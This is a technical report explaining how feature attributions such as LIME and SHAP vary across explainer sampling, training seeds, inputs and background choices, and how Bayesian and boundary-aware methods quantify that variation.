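# Uncertainty in feature attributions: how explanations of machine-learning models vary and how that variation can be decomposed

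## Feature attributions and the ways they can vary

A feature attribution is a list of scores for how much each input feature of a machine-learning model contributed to one prediction. A positive score means the feature raised the model's output, and a negative score means the feature lowered it. Lenders, hospitals and public agencies use these lists to justify decisions to the people affected, guide human reviewers and demonstrate compliance with regulations. Readers mostly treat them as a ranking of the few features that mattered most.

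In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) trained a model on data from the lending platform Lending Club to predict whether a borrower would default, then examined its score for a high-income applicant it would have rejected. The applicant's risk score was 0.28, compared with an average of 0.14 over all applicants. The attribution divided this difference among five features. It assigned 0.10 to the number of recently opened accounts, 0.03 to an address feature, and 0.00 each to credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio. A loan officer who saw these attributions would conclude that the new accounts had caused the rejection and that the credit score had played no part.

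The features listed as the main reasons for a decision can change while the decision stays the same. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that rejects Alice's loan application with high confidence. The leading reasons are her credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. A second run of the same procedure on the same model and input gives savings, checking account and credit history instead. This is explanation uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the attribution scores or the ranking they imply. Uncertainty about the model's prediction (output uncertainty) cannot account for the change, since the prediction stayed the same.

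### How an explainer arrives at its scores

An explainer is a procedure that takes a trained model and an input and returns a feature attribution. For a linear model, $f(x)=\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\dots+\beta_dx_d$, a simple explainer gives feature $i$ the score $\beta_i x_i$. This score measures the feature against a value of zero, which is often arbitrary. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives two equivalent linear models that differ only in which gender is coded as 0. For the same person, the score for gender is 0 under one coding and −10 under the other.

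Nonlinear models have no single coefficient to read off. Gradient attributions use the local slope instead, the partial derivative $\partial f/\partial x_i$ at the input. For an image classifier this gives one number per pixel, a saliency map. Integrated Gradients, a refinement, averages the slope along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$ and multiplies by the distance travelled:

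$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha .$$

With the model, input and baseline fixed, neither calculation involves a random draw.

LIME does. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it for models whose insides are out of reach. LIME makes random variations of the input, for instance by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image, and records the model's prediction for each one. Then it fits a simple linear model $g$ by minimising

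$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2 ,$$

where $z$ is a variation, $z'$ is the list of ones and zeros that marks which words or patches survived, and the weight $\pi_x(z)$ falls as $z$ gets further from the original input. A cap on the number of nonzero coefficients keeps the explanation short. The coefficients of $g$ are the scores, and they depend on which variations the program happened to draw.

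### The Shapley value, SHAP and background data

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among the players who produced it. Chen and colleagues picture a company whose daily profit $v(S)$ depends on the set $S$ of employees who turn up. Let the employees arrive one at a time in random order, and note how much the profit rises when a given person walks in. That person's Shapley value is the average rise over all orders. With features in place of employees, and $v(S)$ for the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present, the score of feature $i$ out of $d$ is

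$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big),$$

where $N$ is the set of all features. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ in a random order.

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that this is the only rule with four properties: the scores add up to the whole payoff, interchangeable players get equal scores, a player who never changes the payoff gets zero, and the scores for a sum of two games are the sums of the scores for each game. The scores are therefore unique once $v$ is given, but a trained model does not supply $v$. The model needs a value for every feature to run, so someone has to decide how to handle absent features.

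Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave the name SHAP to a family of explainers that compute or estimate Shapley values for a prediction. They defined $v(S)$ as the expected prediction given the known values of the features in $S$. That expectation is hard to estimate, and the usual shortcut is to fill the gaps from background data, a collection of rows $z^{(1)},\dots,z^{(K)}$ that typically come from the training set:

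$$v(S)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K} f\big(x_S,\;z^{(k)}_{\bar S}\big).$$

Features in $S$ keep the applicant's own values, and the remaining features, $\bar S$, take their values from the background row. If income is not in $S$, SHAP replaces the applicant's income with each background person's in turn and averages the model's outputs.

When every feature is present, $v$ is the prediction itself. When none is, $v$ is the average prediction over the background rows, which Lundberg and Lee call the base value. The scores therefore satisfy

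$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i=f(x)-\text{base value},$$

the efficiency property. In the Lending Club case the base value of 0.14 and the scores of 0.10 and 0.03 come to 0.27, which matches the prediction of 0.28 up to rounding.

Calculating the scores exactly requires $v$ for all $2^d$ sets of features, which is generally infeasible beyond about twenty features. KernelSHAP, the version that works for any model, evaluates a sample of the sets and estimates the scores by weighted regression. Other programs sample the orders in which features are added. Some kinds of model don't require sampling sets. For example, TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to compute the sum exactly in reasonable time.

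### A worked example

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use a two-feature model to show how attributions can disagree although no one has made a mistake. The model is $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ and the input is $(1,1)$, so the output is 1. Two features can arrive in only two orders, and the formula shrinks to

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\big(v(\{1\})-v(\varnothing)\big)+\tfrac12\big(v(\{1,2\})-v(\{2\})\big),$$

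with the matching expression for $\phi_2$. The table works this out for three choices of a single background row.

| Background row | $v(\varnothing)$ | $v(\{1\})$ | $v(\{2\})$ | $v(\{1,2\})$ | Scores $(\phi_1,\phi_2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | (1/2, 1/2) |
| (0,1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | (1, 0) |
| (1,0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | (0, 1) |

Against the row (0,0), neither feature changes the output without the other, so they share the credit. Against (0,1), the second feature has the value 1 whether it is present or absent, so the whole change from 0 to 1 is attributed to the first. Against (1,0), the whole change is attributed to the second. The output is 1 and the base value is 0 in all three cases, so the scores always sum to 1.

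Now suppose the explainer draws $K$ background rows at random, each equally likely to be (0,1) or (1,0). Merrick and Taly showed that the SHAP scores for a set of background rows are the average of the scores for the individual rows, so $\phi_1$ here is the share of draws that came up (0,1). Its expected value is 1/2, and its variance is $1/(4K)$, the same as for an average of $K$ fair coin tosses. At $K=100$ the standard deviation is 0.05.

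Checking that the scores sum to 1 would not reveal this variation, because any increase in $\phi_1$ is matched by an equal decrease in $\phi_2$. The ranking is less stable than the scores. With 100 rows, each feature scores strictly higher in about 46% of runs (the rest are ties), and two independent runs rank the features in opposite orders about 42% of the time. Adding rows shrinks the standard deviation towards zero but does not settle the order, because the exact scores are equal and any remaining imbalance, however small, determines which feature ranks first.

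### Where variation comes from

In this example, the variation comes from the explainer's sampling. SHAP samples random rows or feature sets, and LIME samples random variations. A number called the seed fixes a program's random choices, so a new seed gives a new random run. Ribeiro and colleagues expected LIME to be fairly robust to sampling noise because it gives distant variations little weight. Madaan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods*, ran LIME 100 and then 1,000 times on one patient from a diabetes dataset, with the classifier and all settings unchanged, and found substantial spread in each feature's score. The explainer variance is the variance across such reruns with the trained model fixed. When an explainer samples orders of arrival independently, this variance is inversely proportional to the number of orders sampled.

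Explanations can also vary with the random seed used in training. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, fine-tuned 200 copies of a language model for each of several text-classification tasks. The copies differed only in the seed, which determined the order of the training texts, the neurons switched off at random during training and the starting weights of the final layer. They kept only models of equivalent accuracy and texts to which all those models gave the same label. Their explainer, layer-wise relevance propagation, passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time. It has no random part, so any difference between two explanations of the same text had to come from the trained models.

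When one class of sentences always contained "John" and the other "James", each model's explanation correlated almost perfectly with the average of the others. When a random word replaced "James", so that only the absence of "John" marked the class, the correlation for that class fell to around 0.7. Relevance propagation can only score words that are present, and no word in those sentences indicated the class. Model variance is the variance of an attribution across trained models, after averaging out any sampling by the explainer.

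Changing the training data can alter attributions, just as changing the seed can. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) compares saliency maps from deep networks whose training sets differ in a single example, and reports that attributions differ even where the predictions agree.

Noise in the input also makes attributions vary. Chiaburu, Bießmann and Haußer (2025), in *Uncertainty Propagation in XAI*, write an explanation as a function of the input, the model's weights and the explainer's settings, and study how noise in the input or the weights affects it. If each input feature has independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, a first-order approximation gives the covariance of the scores as $\sigma^2 JJ^{\top}$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to the inputs. For $f=x_1x_2$, the gradient attribution is $(x_2,x_1)$, so each score has variance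 $\sigma^2$. Unlike the reruns that leave a prediction unchanged, input noise also changes the model's output, whose variance is about $2\sigma^2$ at $(1,1)$.

The approximation can fail badly. On a classifier of handwritten digits, Chiaburu and colleagues found that the variance of gradient-based explanations did not fall when they reduced the input noise. This plateau disappeared when they removed the network's ReLU activation. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, which puts kinks in the network's output, and the gradient can jump at a kink even when the input barely changes.

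Finally, attributions can vary because a person chooses another method or background, which involves no randomness. For the function $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, the plain gradient is $(1,1)$, while Integrated Gradients gives $(1/2,1/2)$ from the baseline $(0,0)$ and $(0,1)$ from the baseline $(1,0)$.

### Error around a target, or another target

Only some of these differences are errors. The target quantity is the exact attribution that an explainer estimates, and it is determined by the model, the input and the definition of an absent feature. Sampling error scatters estimates around one target, and with a sound estimator, more samples bring them closer to it. If the target differs between explanations, more samples measure the difference more precisely but do not remove it.

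Merrick and Taly's loan example illustrates this. They explained the same refusal twice, first with all applicants as the background and then with only accepted applicants. The base value fell from 0.14 to 0.05, while the attributions rose from zero to 0.02 each for credit score and income and to 0.03 for the debt-to-income ratio. Sampling error cannot explain the shift, because the 95% intervals were no wider than ±0.0007. The first explanation shows why the applicant looked riskier than the average applicant, while the second compares the applicant with people who got a loan, which is probably the comparison a refused borrower cares about.

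Their toy model of a removal firm isolates the effect. The firm hires only men who are good lifters, which for yes-or-no features is again $x_1x_2$. For a man who lifts well, both features equal 1 and the model treats them symmetrically. The background puts a weight of 0.1 on (0,0), 0.4 on (1,0) and 0.5 on (1,1). Averaging the single-row scores with these weights (a row identical to the input gives zeros) yields 0.05 for being male and 0.45 for lifting. The gap is exactly ninefold and arises entirely because most people in the background are men.

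Defining an absent feature differently changes the attribution being estimated, even with the same data. Suppose the firm's model ignores lifting and hires every man. Filling in absent features from the background gives 0.10 to being male and 0 to lifting. Lundberg and Lee's original definition, which uses the expected prediction given the known features, gives 0.05 to each, because everyone in this population who lifts well is a man, so knowing that someone lifts well reveals their sex. Whether a feature that the model never uses should get credit for its correlation with one it does use depends on what the reader wants to know.

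Whether a difference between attributions counts as error or as a change of target can also depend on what someone has declared in advance. If a bank declares its whole training set to be the background, 100 rows drawn from it produce a noisy estimate. If it declares those 100 rows to be the background, an exact calculation on them has no error, and another 100 rows define another target. Retraining is harder to classify. Every trained model has its own target quantity, so the scores would differ between training seeds even if the explainer were perfect. One can average over the random seeds, but the average describes the models that the training procedure tends to produce, and the attribution for the one model that refused Alice may be far from it.

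### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Researchers distinguish two kinds of uncertainty in predictions. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data that more observations of the same kind would not remove. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge of the right model, which more data can reduce. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier, 2025) illustrates the difference with a coin. Observing more tosses improves the estimate of the coin's bias but doesn't make the next toss predictable.

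The law of total variance puts this into a formula. For any random quantity $Y$ with finite variance and any other random quantity $M$,

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\mathbb{E}\big(\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid M)\big)+\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}(Y\mid M)\big).$$

Let $Y$ be 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and let $M$ be the coin's unknown chance of heads, either 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability. The total variance of $Y$ is 0.25. The aleatoric part is the average variance when the coin is known, $\mathbb{E}(\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid M))$, which is 0.24. The epistemic part is the variance between the two possible coins, $\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}(Y\mid M))$, which is 0.01. Enough tosses would remove the epistemic part but not the aleatoric part. For classifiers, Sokol and colleagues describe a similar split that uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. They train an ensemble of models and take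 the average entropy of the models' separate predictions as the aleatoric part. The epistemic part is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus that average entropy.

The law is an identity that holds whatever $M$ stands for, but the names given to its terms do not always fit. For example, if $Y$ is an attribution score and $M$ is the trained model, the average variance within a model is the explainer's sampling noise. More computation would reduce this noise, which is unrelated to randomness in the data. Even for predictions, what the names refer to depends on the model class and the features. Sokol and colleagues point out that a flexible class of models leaves more epistemic uncertainty than a rigid one on the same data, and that an extra feature can make apparent randomness predictable.

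Chiaburu and colleagues apply the terms to explanations, using noise in the weights to approximate epistemic uncertainty and noise in the input to capture aspects of aleatoric uncertainty. They set the noise levels by hand and disturbed only the final layer's weights, which limits how well their experiments support this interpretation. The variances measure how sensitive an explanation is to a disturbance of a chosen size, but not how large a disturbance the data would justify.

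### Explaining why a model is uncertain

Related research has a different aim, which is to identify the features that make a prediction uncertain. In *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023) give the example of an outcome $Y$ that follows a normal distribution with mean $X$ and variance $Z^2$. The best prediction of $Y$ is $X$, so ordinary Shapley values give $X$ all the credit and $Z$ none, although $Z$ alone determines how far off the prediction is likely to be. They replace the prediction in $v(S)$ with the entropy of the outcome given the features in $S$, so that $Z$ receives a nonzero score.

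Iversen, Witzke and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Drivers of Predictive Aleatoric Uncertainty*, use a simpler method. They give a neural network a second output for the variance of its prediction and apply standard explainers, such as KernelSHAP, to that output. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, a 2026 evaluation study, calls such methods uncertainty attribution and describes versions for aleatoric, epistemic and total predictive uncertainty.

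These methods explain uncertainty in the model's output. Their scores are feature attributions, so they can also vary from run to run for all the reasons above. This report is about that uncertainty in the scores, which can exist even when the output has none. In the $x_1x_2$ example, the output is 1 every time, but the score for $x_1$ still has a standard deviation of 0.05 with 100 background rows.

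## Bayesian LIME and SHAP: intervals for sampling error in one fixed model

Rerunning the explainer many times measures its variance directly but multiplies the computation needed for every explanation. The reruns often agree well. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), two runs of KernelSHAP on the same input ranked the features almost identically, with a median rank correlation of 0.997. For LIME the median was 0.944, and its scores varied about five times as much as KernelSHAP's on a common scale. But the noise depends on the model, the input and the number of samples, and someone who has run the explainer only once cannot tell how large it is.

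Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, proposed a way to get an interval for every score from a single run. LIME and KernelSHAP both fit a weighted linear regression and use its coefficients as the scores. Slack and colleagues make this regression Bayesian by putting a prior distribution on the coefficients and updating it with the model's outputs to get a posterior. The resulting explainers, BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, report a credible interval for each score, a range that contains the score with a stated posterior probability, usually 95%.

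One example comes from COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants labeled by whether they were rearrested within two years. LIME gave contradictory scores for the same defendant with 100 and with 2,000 perturbations (random variations of the input). BayesLIME's intervals overlapped at 100 perturbations, so no feature clearly ranked first. At 2,000, the intervals were narrow enough to rank the defendant's sex first.

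### The regression and its two uncertainties

For a perturbation $z$ with weight $\pi_x(z)$, Slack and colleagues assume that the model's output is

$$y=\phi^{\top}z+\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal N\!\left(0,\frac{\sigma^2}{\pi_x(z)}\right),$$

where $\phi$ is the list of scores and $\epsilon$ is the gap between the model and the linear fit. The trained model returns the same output every time it receives the same $z$, so $\epsilon$ is not measurement noise. It stands for misfit, and dividing by the weight allows a larger misfit at perturbations that count for less.

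The priors are

$$\phi\mid\sigma^2\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I),\qquad \sigma^2\sim\text{Inv-}\chi^2(n_0,\sigma_0^2).$$

The second is a standard distribution for an unknown variance, in which $n_0$ acts as the number of earlier observations behind the guess $\sigma_0^2$. BayesLIME and BayesSHAP set both numbers close to zero so that the guess has almost no influence. Let $Z$ hold the $N$ perturbations as rows, $Y$ the model's outputs and $\Pi$ the weights on its diagonal. The posterior then has a closed form:

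$$\phi\mid\sigma^2,Z,Y\sim\mathcal N(\hat\phi,\,V\sigma^2),\qquad V=(Z^{\top}\Pi Z+I)^{-1},\qquad \hat\phi=VZ^{\top}\Pi Y.$$

The posterior for $\sigma^2$ has the same form as its prior. The number of observations rises from $n_0$ to $n_0+N$, and the new guess is the average of $\sigma_0^2$ and $s^2$, weighted by $n_0$ and $N$, where

$$s^2=\frac1N\left[(Y-Z\hat\phi)^{\top}\Pi\,(Y-Z\hat\phi)+\hat\phi^{\top}\hat\phi\right].$$

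The posterior mean $\hat\phi$ equals the scores that LIME or KernelSHAP would return with the same perturbations, weights and penalty, so the Bayesian version only adds a posterior distribution around those scores.

That spread is the uncertainty in the scores. A second uncertainty is how well any linear function can match the model near the input. Slack and colleagues derive a posterior for $\epsilon$, a Student's t distribution centred on zero, and use its density at zero to measure the quality of the fit, with a higher density meaning a closer fit. As $N$ grows, $V$ and the uncertainty in the scores shrink towards zero, while $s^2$ approaches the average squared misfit of the best linear function.

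The model $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$ shows the difference between sampling error and misfit. Suppose an absent feature takes the value 0, every perturbation has equal weight and the fit includes a constant term. The best linear function is then $-\tfrac14+\tfrac12z_1+\tfrac12z_2$, which gives each feature a score of 1/2 and misses the model's output by exactly 1/4 at all four possible perturbations. With $N$ random perturbations, each score has a variance of about $1/(4N)$, so the 95% interval is $0.5\pm0.10$ at 100 perturbations and $0.5\pm0.01$ at 10,000. The misfit of the best linear function is 1/4 at any sample size, because no linear function can match the product at all four points.

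### How many perturbations to draw, and which

LIME and KernelSHAP leave the number of perturbations to the user. Slack and colleagues estimate it from a small trial. The explainer first draws $S$ seed perturbations, fits the regression, and records the weighted squared error $s_S^2$ and the average weight $\bar\pi$. If each feature is present with probability 1/2, the variance of a score after $N$ perturbations is roughly

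$$\mathrm{Var}(\phi_i)\approx\frac{4s_S^2}{\bar\pi N}.$$

The 4 appears because a feature that is present half the time has a variance of 1/4. Next, the user picks a tolerance $w$ and sets it equal to 1.96 standard deviations, the usual multiple for 95%. Solving for $N$ and subtracting the seeds gives the number still to draw:

$$G=\frac{4s_S^2}{\bar\pi\,(w/1.96)^2}-S .$$

Slack and colleagues call $w$ the width of the interval, but in this formula it is the distance from the centre to either end. Making the whole interval $w$ wide requires four times as many perturbations in total.

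In the product example, $s_S^2$ is about 1/16 and $\bar\pi$ is 1. A tolerance of 0.05 requires about 384 perturbations in total, so after 200 seed perturbations the explainer needs about 184 more. Halving the tolerance to 0.025 raises the total to about 1,540. These estimates assume that the misfit on the seed perturbations is typical.

Slack and colleagues tested the formula on 100 images of the digit 4 from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using 200 seeds and six tolerances. The observed intervals were close to the requested ones. The number of perturbations needed ranged from 200 to 5,000 across images at the loosest tolerance and reached 20,000 at tighter ones, so a single default setting would use too many queries on some images and too few on others.

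When each query to the model is slow, the explainer can also choose its perturbations. In focused sampling it generates a pool of candidates and calculates for each one the variance of the regression's prediction,

$$\mathrm{var}(\hat y(z))=(z^{\top}Vz+1)\,s^2\,\frac{N}{N-2}.$$

It then draws a random batch, favouring high-variance candidates, queries the model only on that batch, refits and repeats. Only the term $z^{\top}Vz$ differs between candidates. This term is large for combinations of features whose effects earlier perturbations have left poorly determined, and it contains no information about where the model is nonlinear.

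Choosing perturbations this way could bias the scores, because the best linear fit to a nonlinear model depends on how often each perturbation occurs. If the sampler never drew the case with both features absent, the regression for $x_1x_2$ would fit the remaining three points perfectly and return scores of $(1,1)$ instead of $(1/2,1/2)$. Slack and colleagues checked for such a bias on photographs of French bulldogs, using scores from 10,000 random perturbations as the reference. Random sampling took at least 450 queries to come within a total distance of 0.1 of the reference scores. Focused sampling took 300, and its distance fell to about 0.06 by 1,000 queries, so any bias on these images was small.

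Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, point out that the rule ignores how close a candidate is to the input. Their method, EAGLE, ranks candidates by $\pi_x(z)\,z^{\top}Vz$, which for this regression is equivalent to maximising the expected information about the scores. On six datasets, EAGLE shrank the posterior as much with 310 to 390 queries as BayesLIME did with 500. For a random forest trained on COMPAS, 500 perturbations took plain LIME 0.11 seconds, EAGLE 8.2 and BayesLIME 14.6, so choosing perturbations carefully is worthwhile only when the model itself is slow to run.

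### Do the intervals hold?

Slack and colleagues tested coverage by computing 95% intervals from 100 perturbations and counting how often the intervals contained the scores from a refit with 10,000. They used random forests for COMPAS and German Credit (1,000 loan applications), and neural networks for MNIST and ImageNet photographs. Each image's features were 20 patches of neighbouring pixels.

| Data | BayesLIME coverage (%) | BayesSHAP coverage (%) |
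|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 95.5 | 87.9 |
| German Credit | 96.9 | 89.6 |
| MNIST, seven digits | 95.2 to 97.2 | 90.1 to 98.4 |
| ImageNet, four classes | 91.4 to 94.8 | 89.2 to 94.6 |

BayesLIME's intervals come close to their target coverage, but BayesSHAP's miss about 12% of the reference scores on COMPAS when they should miss 5%. One likely reason is that the regression's error term assumes larger misfit where the weight is smaller. This is plausible for LIME, whose weights fall with distance. KernelSHAP's weights come from the Shapley formula and depend only on how many features are present, so there is no reason to expect them to be related to the size of the misfit.

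Treating misfit as random noise can also make an interval too wide. After the explainer has evaluated all four perturbations of the product model, the best linear fit is known exactly, but the same variance formula still gives an interval of about $\pm0.5$.

Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, get intervals without this assumption by deriving an unbiased version of KernelSHAP. Its errors approach a normal distribution with variance proportional to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of sampled feature sets, and they estimate that variance from the samples. The original KernelSHAP is harder to analyse, so they calculate several independent estimates from small batches during the run and scale their variance down to the full sample. Sampling stops when the largest standard deviation falls below a chosen fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. If all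 the scores are nearly equal, that gap is close to zero and the rule requires a very large sample. Covert and Lee also found that pairing every sampled set with its complement cut the number of samples needed by a factor of nine on average. The software package that *shapr* (2025) describes also adds feature sets until standard deviations from resampling fall below a threshold.

Slack and colleagues' claim about stability is less well supported. They measured how much an explanation changes between an input and its close neighbours, relative to the distance between the inputs, and reported that BayesLIME and BayesSHAP were 53% more stable on average than LIME and SHAP. The gain was significant in every case except BayesSHAP on German Credit. However, the Bayesian and ordinary versions return the same scores when given the same perturbations, so the improvement must come from focused sampling.

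Later comparisons of repeated runs on one input did not find BayesLIME consistently more stable than LIME. Chugh and colleagues compared the top five features between runs by dividing the number of shared features by the number that appeared in either list. BayesLIME and LIME were level on COMPAS (0.770 and 0.772) and close on the other three tabular datasets, and BayesLIME was somewhat ahead on images. Madaan and colleagues scored disagreement between rankings as one minus Kendall's coefficient of concordance, so a score of 0 means that all runs produced the same ranking and 1 means that the rankings had nothing in common. On the diabetes data, BayesLIME scored 0.862 and LIME 0.160. BayesLIME's intervals could still be accurate, because an interval can describe the noise in an attribution without reducing it.

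Slack and colleagues tested the second uncertainty, the density at zero, separately. For each of 15 digit images, they used it to choose the best of several BayesLIME explanations, hid the pixels that explanation ranked highest, and asked 31 people to name the digit. People guessed wrong 30.7% of the time, compared with 25.7% when the hidden pixels came from LIME explanations chosen by a standard measure of fit. This suggests that the density at zero helps identify explanations that highlight the pixels people rely on.

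### What a 95% interval covers and omits

If its assumptions hold, the interval gives a likely range for the score the explainer would reach with unlimited perturbations drawn in the same way. It applies to one trained model, one input, one set of weights and one way of filling in absent features. Retraining the model or changing the background changes the quantity being estimated, and the interval does not account for that change. In Merrick and Taly's loan example, the intervals were very narrow even though a new background would change the scores.

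A narrow interval also does not mean that the linear description is good, as the $x_1x_2$ example shows. Slack and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like LIME and SHAP, can fail when the model is strongly curved. Readers need both of the uncertainties they calculate, but the usual bar chart with intervals shows only one.

Later methods widen the interval to include uncertainty about the model itself. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) keeps the structure of a decision tree fixed and examines how its attribution scores would change if a few extra training examples of unknown class landed in its leaves. A leaf's output is the share of its training examples that belong to the target class. If 3 of 4 examples do, one more example moves the output from 0.75 to either 0.60 or 0.80. If 300 of 400 do, one more example barely changes it. TreeSHAP has no sampling error for such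 a tree, but scores that depend on small leaves are still sensitive to a few extra examples. *Explaining the Uncertain* (Chau, Muandet and Sejdinovic, 2023) combines BayesSHAP's sampling error with uncertainty about the predictive function for Gaussian process models.

### GPEC: adding the shape of the decision boundary

Hill, Masoomi and colleagues (2022), in *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers*, keep the model fixed and add a term for uncertainty due to the shape of the classifier's decision boundary. This boundary is the set of inputs where the classifier switches from one class to another. Where it twists, two patients with nearly the same measurements and the same prediction can have different top features, yet BayesLIME and BayesSHAP may report a narrow interval for both. Hill and colleagues argue that a user should know when an explanation would not hold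 for a very similar input.

Their method is called GPEC, for Gaussian Process Explanation Uncertainty. It takes the attributions $E_n$ of a set of reference inputs $X_n$ and writes the score of feature $d$ as

$$E_{n,d}=\mathcal H_d(X_n)+\eta_{n,d},\qquad \eta_{n,d}\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2_{n,d}).$$

Here $\mathcal H_d$ is a smooth underlying function and $\eta$ is the explainer's sampling noise, whose variance can be estimated with BayesSHAP or from reruns. The prior for $\mathcal H_d$ is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions specified by a kernel $k(x,x')$, which sets the covariance between the function's values at $x$ and $x'$.

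GPEC builds its kernel from the decision boundary in three steps. It first samples points on the boundary and estimates the distance $d_{\text{geo}}(m,m')$ between each pair along the boundary, the way a walker measures distance over hills. Two boundary points have the similarity

$$k_{\text{EG}}(m,m')=\exp\big(-\lambda\,d_{\text{geo}}(m,m')\big).$$

Most inputs do not lie on the boundary, so the second step gives each input $x$ its own weighting of the boundary points, proportional to $\exp(-\rho\lVert x-m\rVert^2)$, which favours those nearby. The third step averages over pairs:

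$$k_{\text{WEG}}(x,x')=\mathbb E\big[k_{\text{EG}}(m,m')\big],$$

with $m$ drawn from the weighting for $x$ and $m'$ from the weighting for $x'$. A twisting boundary makes the walk longer and the similarity lower. Hill and colleagues prove that bending a boundary made of flat pieces reduces the kernel's value, with an argument that covers sufficiently small $\rho$.

For a new input $x^*$, the combined uncertainty is the usual Gaussian process variance,

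$$\mathbb V_d(x^*)=k(x^*,x^*)-k_*^{\top}\,(K+\Sigma_d)^{-1}k_*,$$

where $k_*$ lists the similarities between $x^*$ and the reference inputs, $K$ holds the similarities among those inputs, and $\Sigma_d$ has the explainer's noise variances on its diagonal. The attribution values themselves do not appear. With an explainer that has no random part, $\Sigma_d$ is zero and every feature of an input gets the same uncertainty.

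The two sources of uncertainty do not add like independent variances. With a single reference input and a kernel scaled so that each input has similarity 1 with itself, the formula becomes $1-k^2/(1+\sigma^2)$. A noise variance of 0.1 then raises the total from 0.19 to 0.26 at $k=0.9$, but only from 0.75 to 0.77 at $k=0.5$. Hill and colleagues isolate the explainer's part by subtracting the noise-free result from the combined one. That difference depends on the boundary as well as the noise, so it is not the explainer variance.

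In a synthetic test with a boundary that oscillates in the middle of the range, GPEC's uncertainty was highest in the middle, while BayesSHAP, BayesLIME and a third method gave nearly uniform values. Hill and colleagues also trained models with increasing penalties on complexity. As the penalty rose, GPEC's average uncertainty fell from 1.57 to 1.16 on census data and from 2.67 to 0.25 on German Credit, while BayesSHAP's barely changed. On MNIST, BayesLIME's intervals narrowed too, from 2.45 to 0.74. The results confirm that GPEC's kernel responds to the boundary's complexity, as designed, but they don't establish that attributions vary more where GPEC's uncertainty is high.

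GPEC also measures a different kind of uncertainty from BayesLIME. Its variance reflects how well the explanations of other inputs would predict the explanation of a given input, even though the user can calculate that explanation directly. In a model of type-2 diabetes risk, for example, the number of overnight hospital stays had little influence on the predictions for patients with three or four stays, and GPEC marked those scores as uncertain. Hill and colleagues suspect that the model had overfitted to the few patients with several stays. Such a warning can point users to a region where the model may be unreliable, although the scores may correctly describe how the model behaves there.

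GPEC works only for classifiers. Sampling the boundary took about 36 minutes for the census model. After that, GPEC took 0.11 seconds for 100 inputs, compared with 140 seconds for BayesSHAP.

### Inputs with almost no rerun uncertainty

The decision boundary may also affect ordinary sampling noise. Madaan and colleagues measured the disagreement between LIME rankings for 1,000 inputs from the diabetes data and 1,000 from a synthetic dataset with 100 features. In both, the inputs fell into two groups, one with disagreement near zero, which they called stable instances, and one with clearly more. About 69% of the diabetes inputs counted as stable with a cut-off of 0.02, and about 28% of the synthetic inputs did with a much looser cut-off of 0.2.

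Their diagnosis rests on earlier work that found that LIME's scores are close to those at the nearest point on the decision boundary. If one boundary point is clearly nearest, every run reflects the boundary's slope there. If several are about equally near, each run samples a different mixture of them, and their slopes can point in different directions. Madaan and colleagues therefore classify an input as stable if the second-nearest boundary point is at least 5% further away than the nearest. Averaged over both datasets and over LIME and KernelSHAP, 89.2% of the inputs classified as stable were stable, and the rule identified 95.1% of all stable inputs.

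The rule predicts well, but it is less clear what it measures. On a continuous boundary, points beside the nearest one are almost as near, so there is no second-nearest point until a search picks out separate candidates. Madaan and colleagues used a random search with 100,000 samples and counted the candidates within 5% of the nearest distance. For the diabetes data, the average count was 29.8 for a support vector machine with a curved boundary and 3.67 for logistic regression. Logistic regression has a flat boundary with exactly one nearest point, so part of the count comes from the search rather than the model.

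## Rerunning SHAP with different seeds

BayesSHAP's intervals describe how much each score might vary, but many readers use an explanation only as a ranked list of reasons. Hwang and colleagues measured how often that list changes. They ran SHAP repeatedly on the same inputs, changing either the seed used to train the model or the one used to sample the background rows, and compared the resulting attributions in pairs.

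### The design

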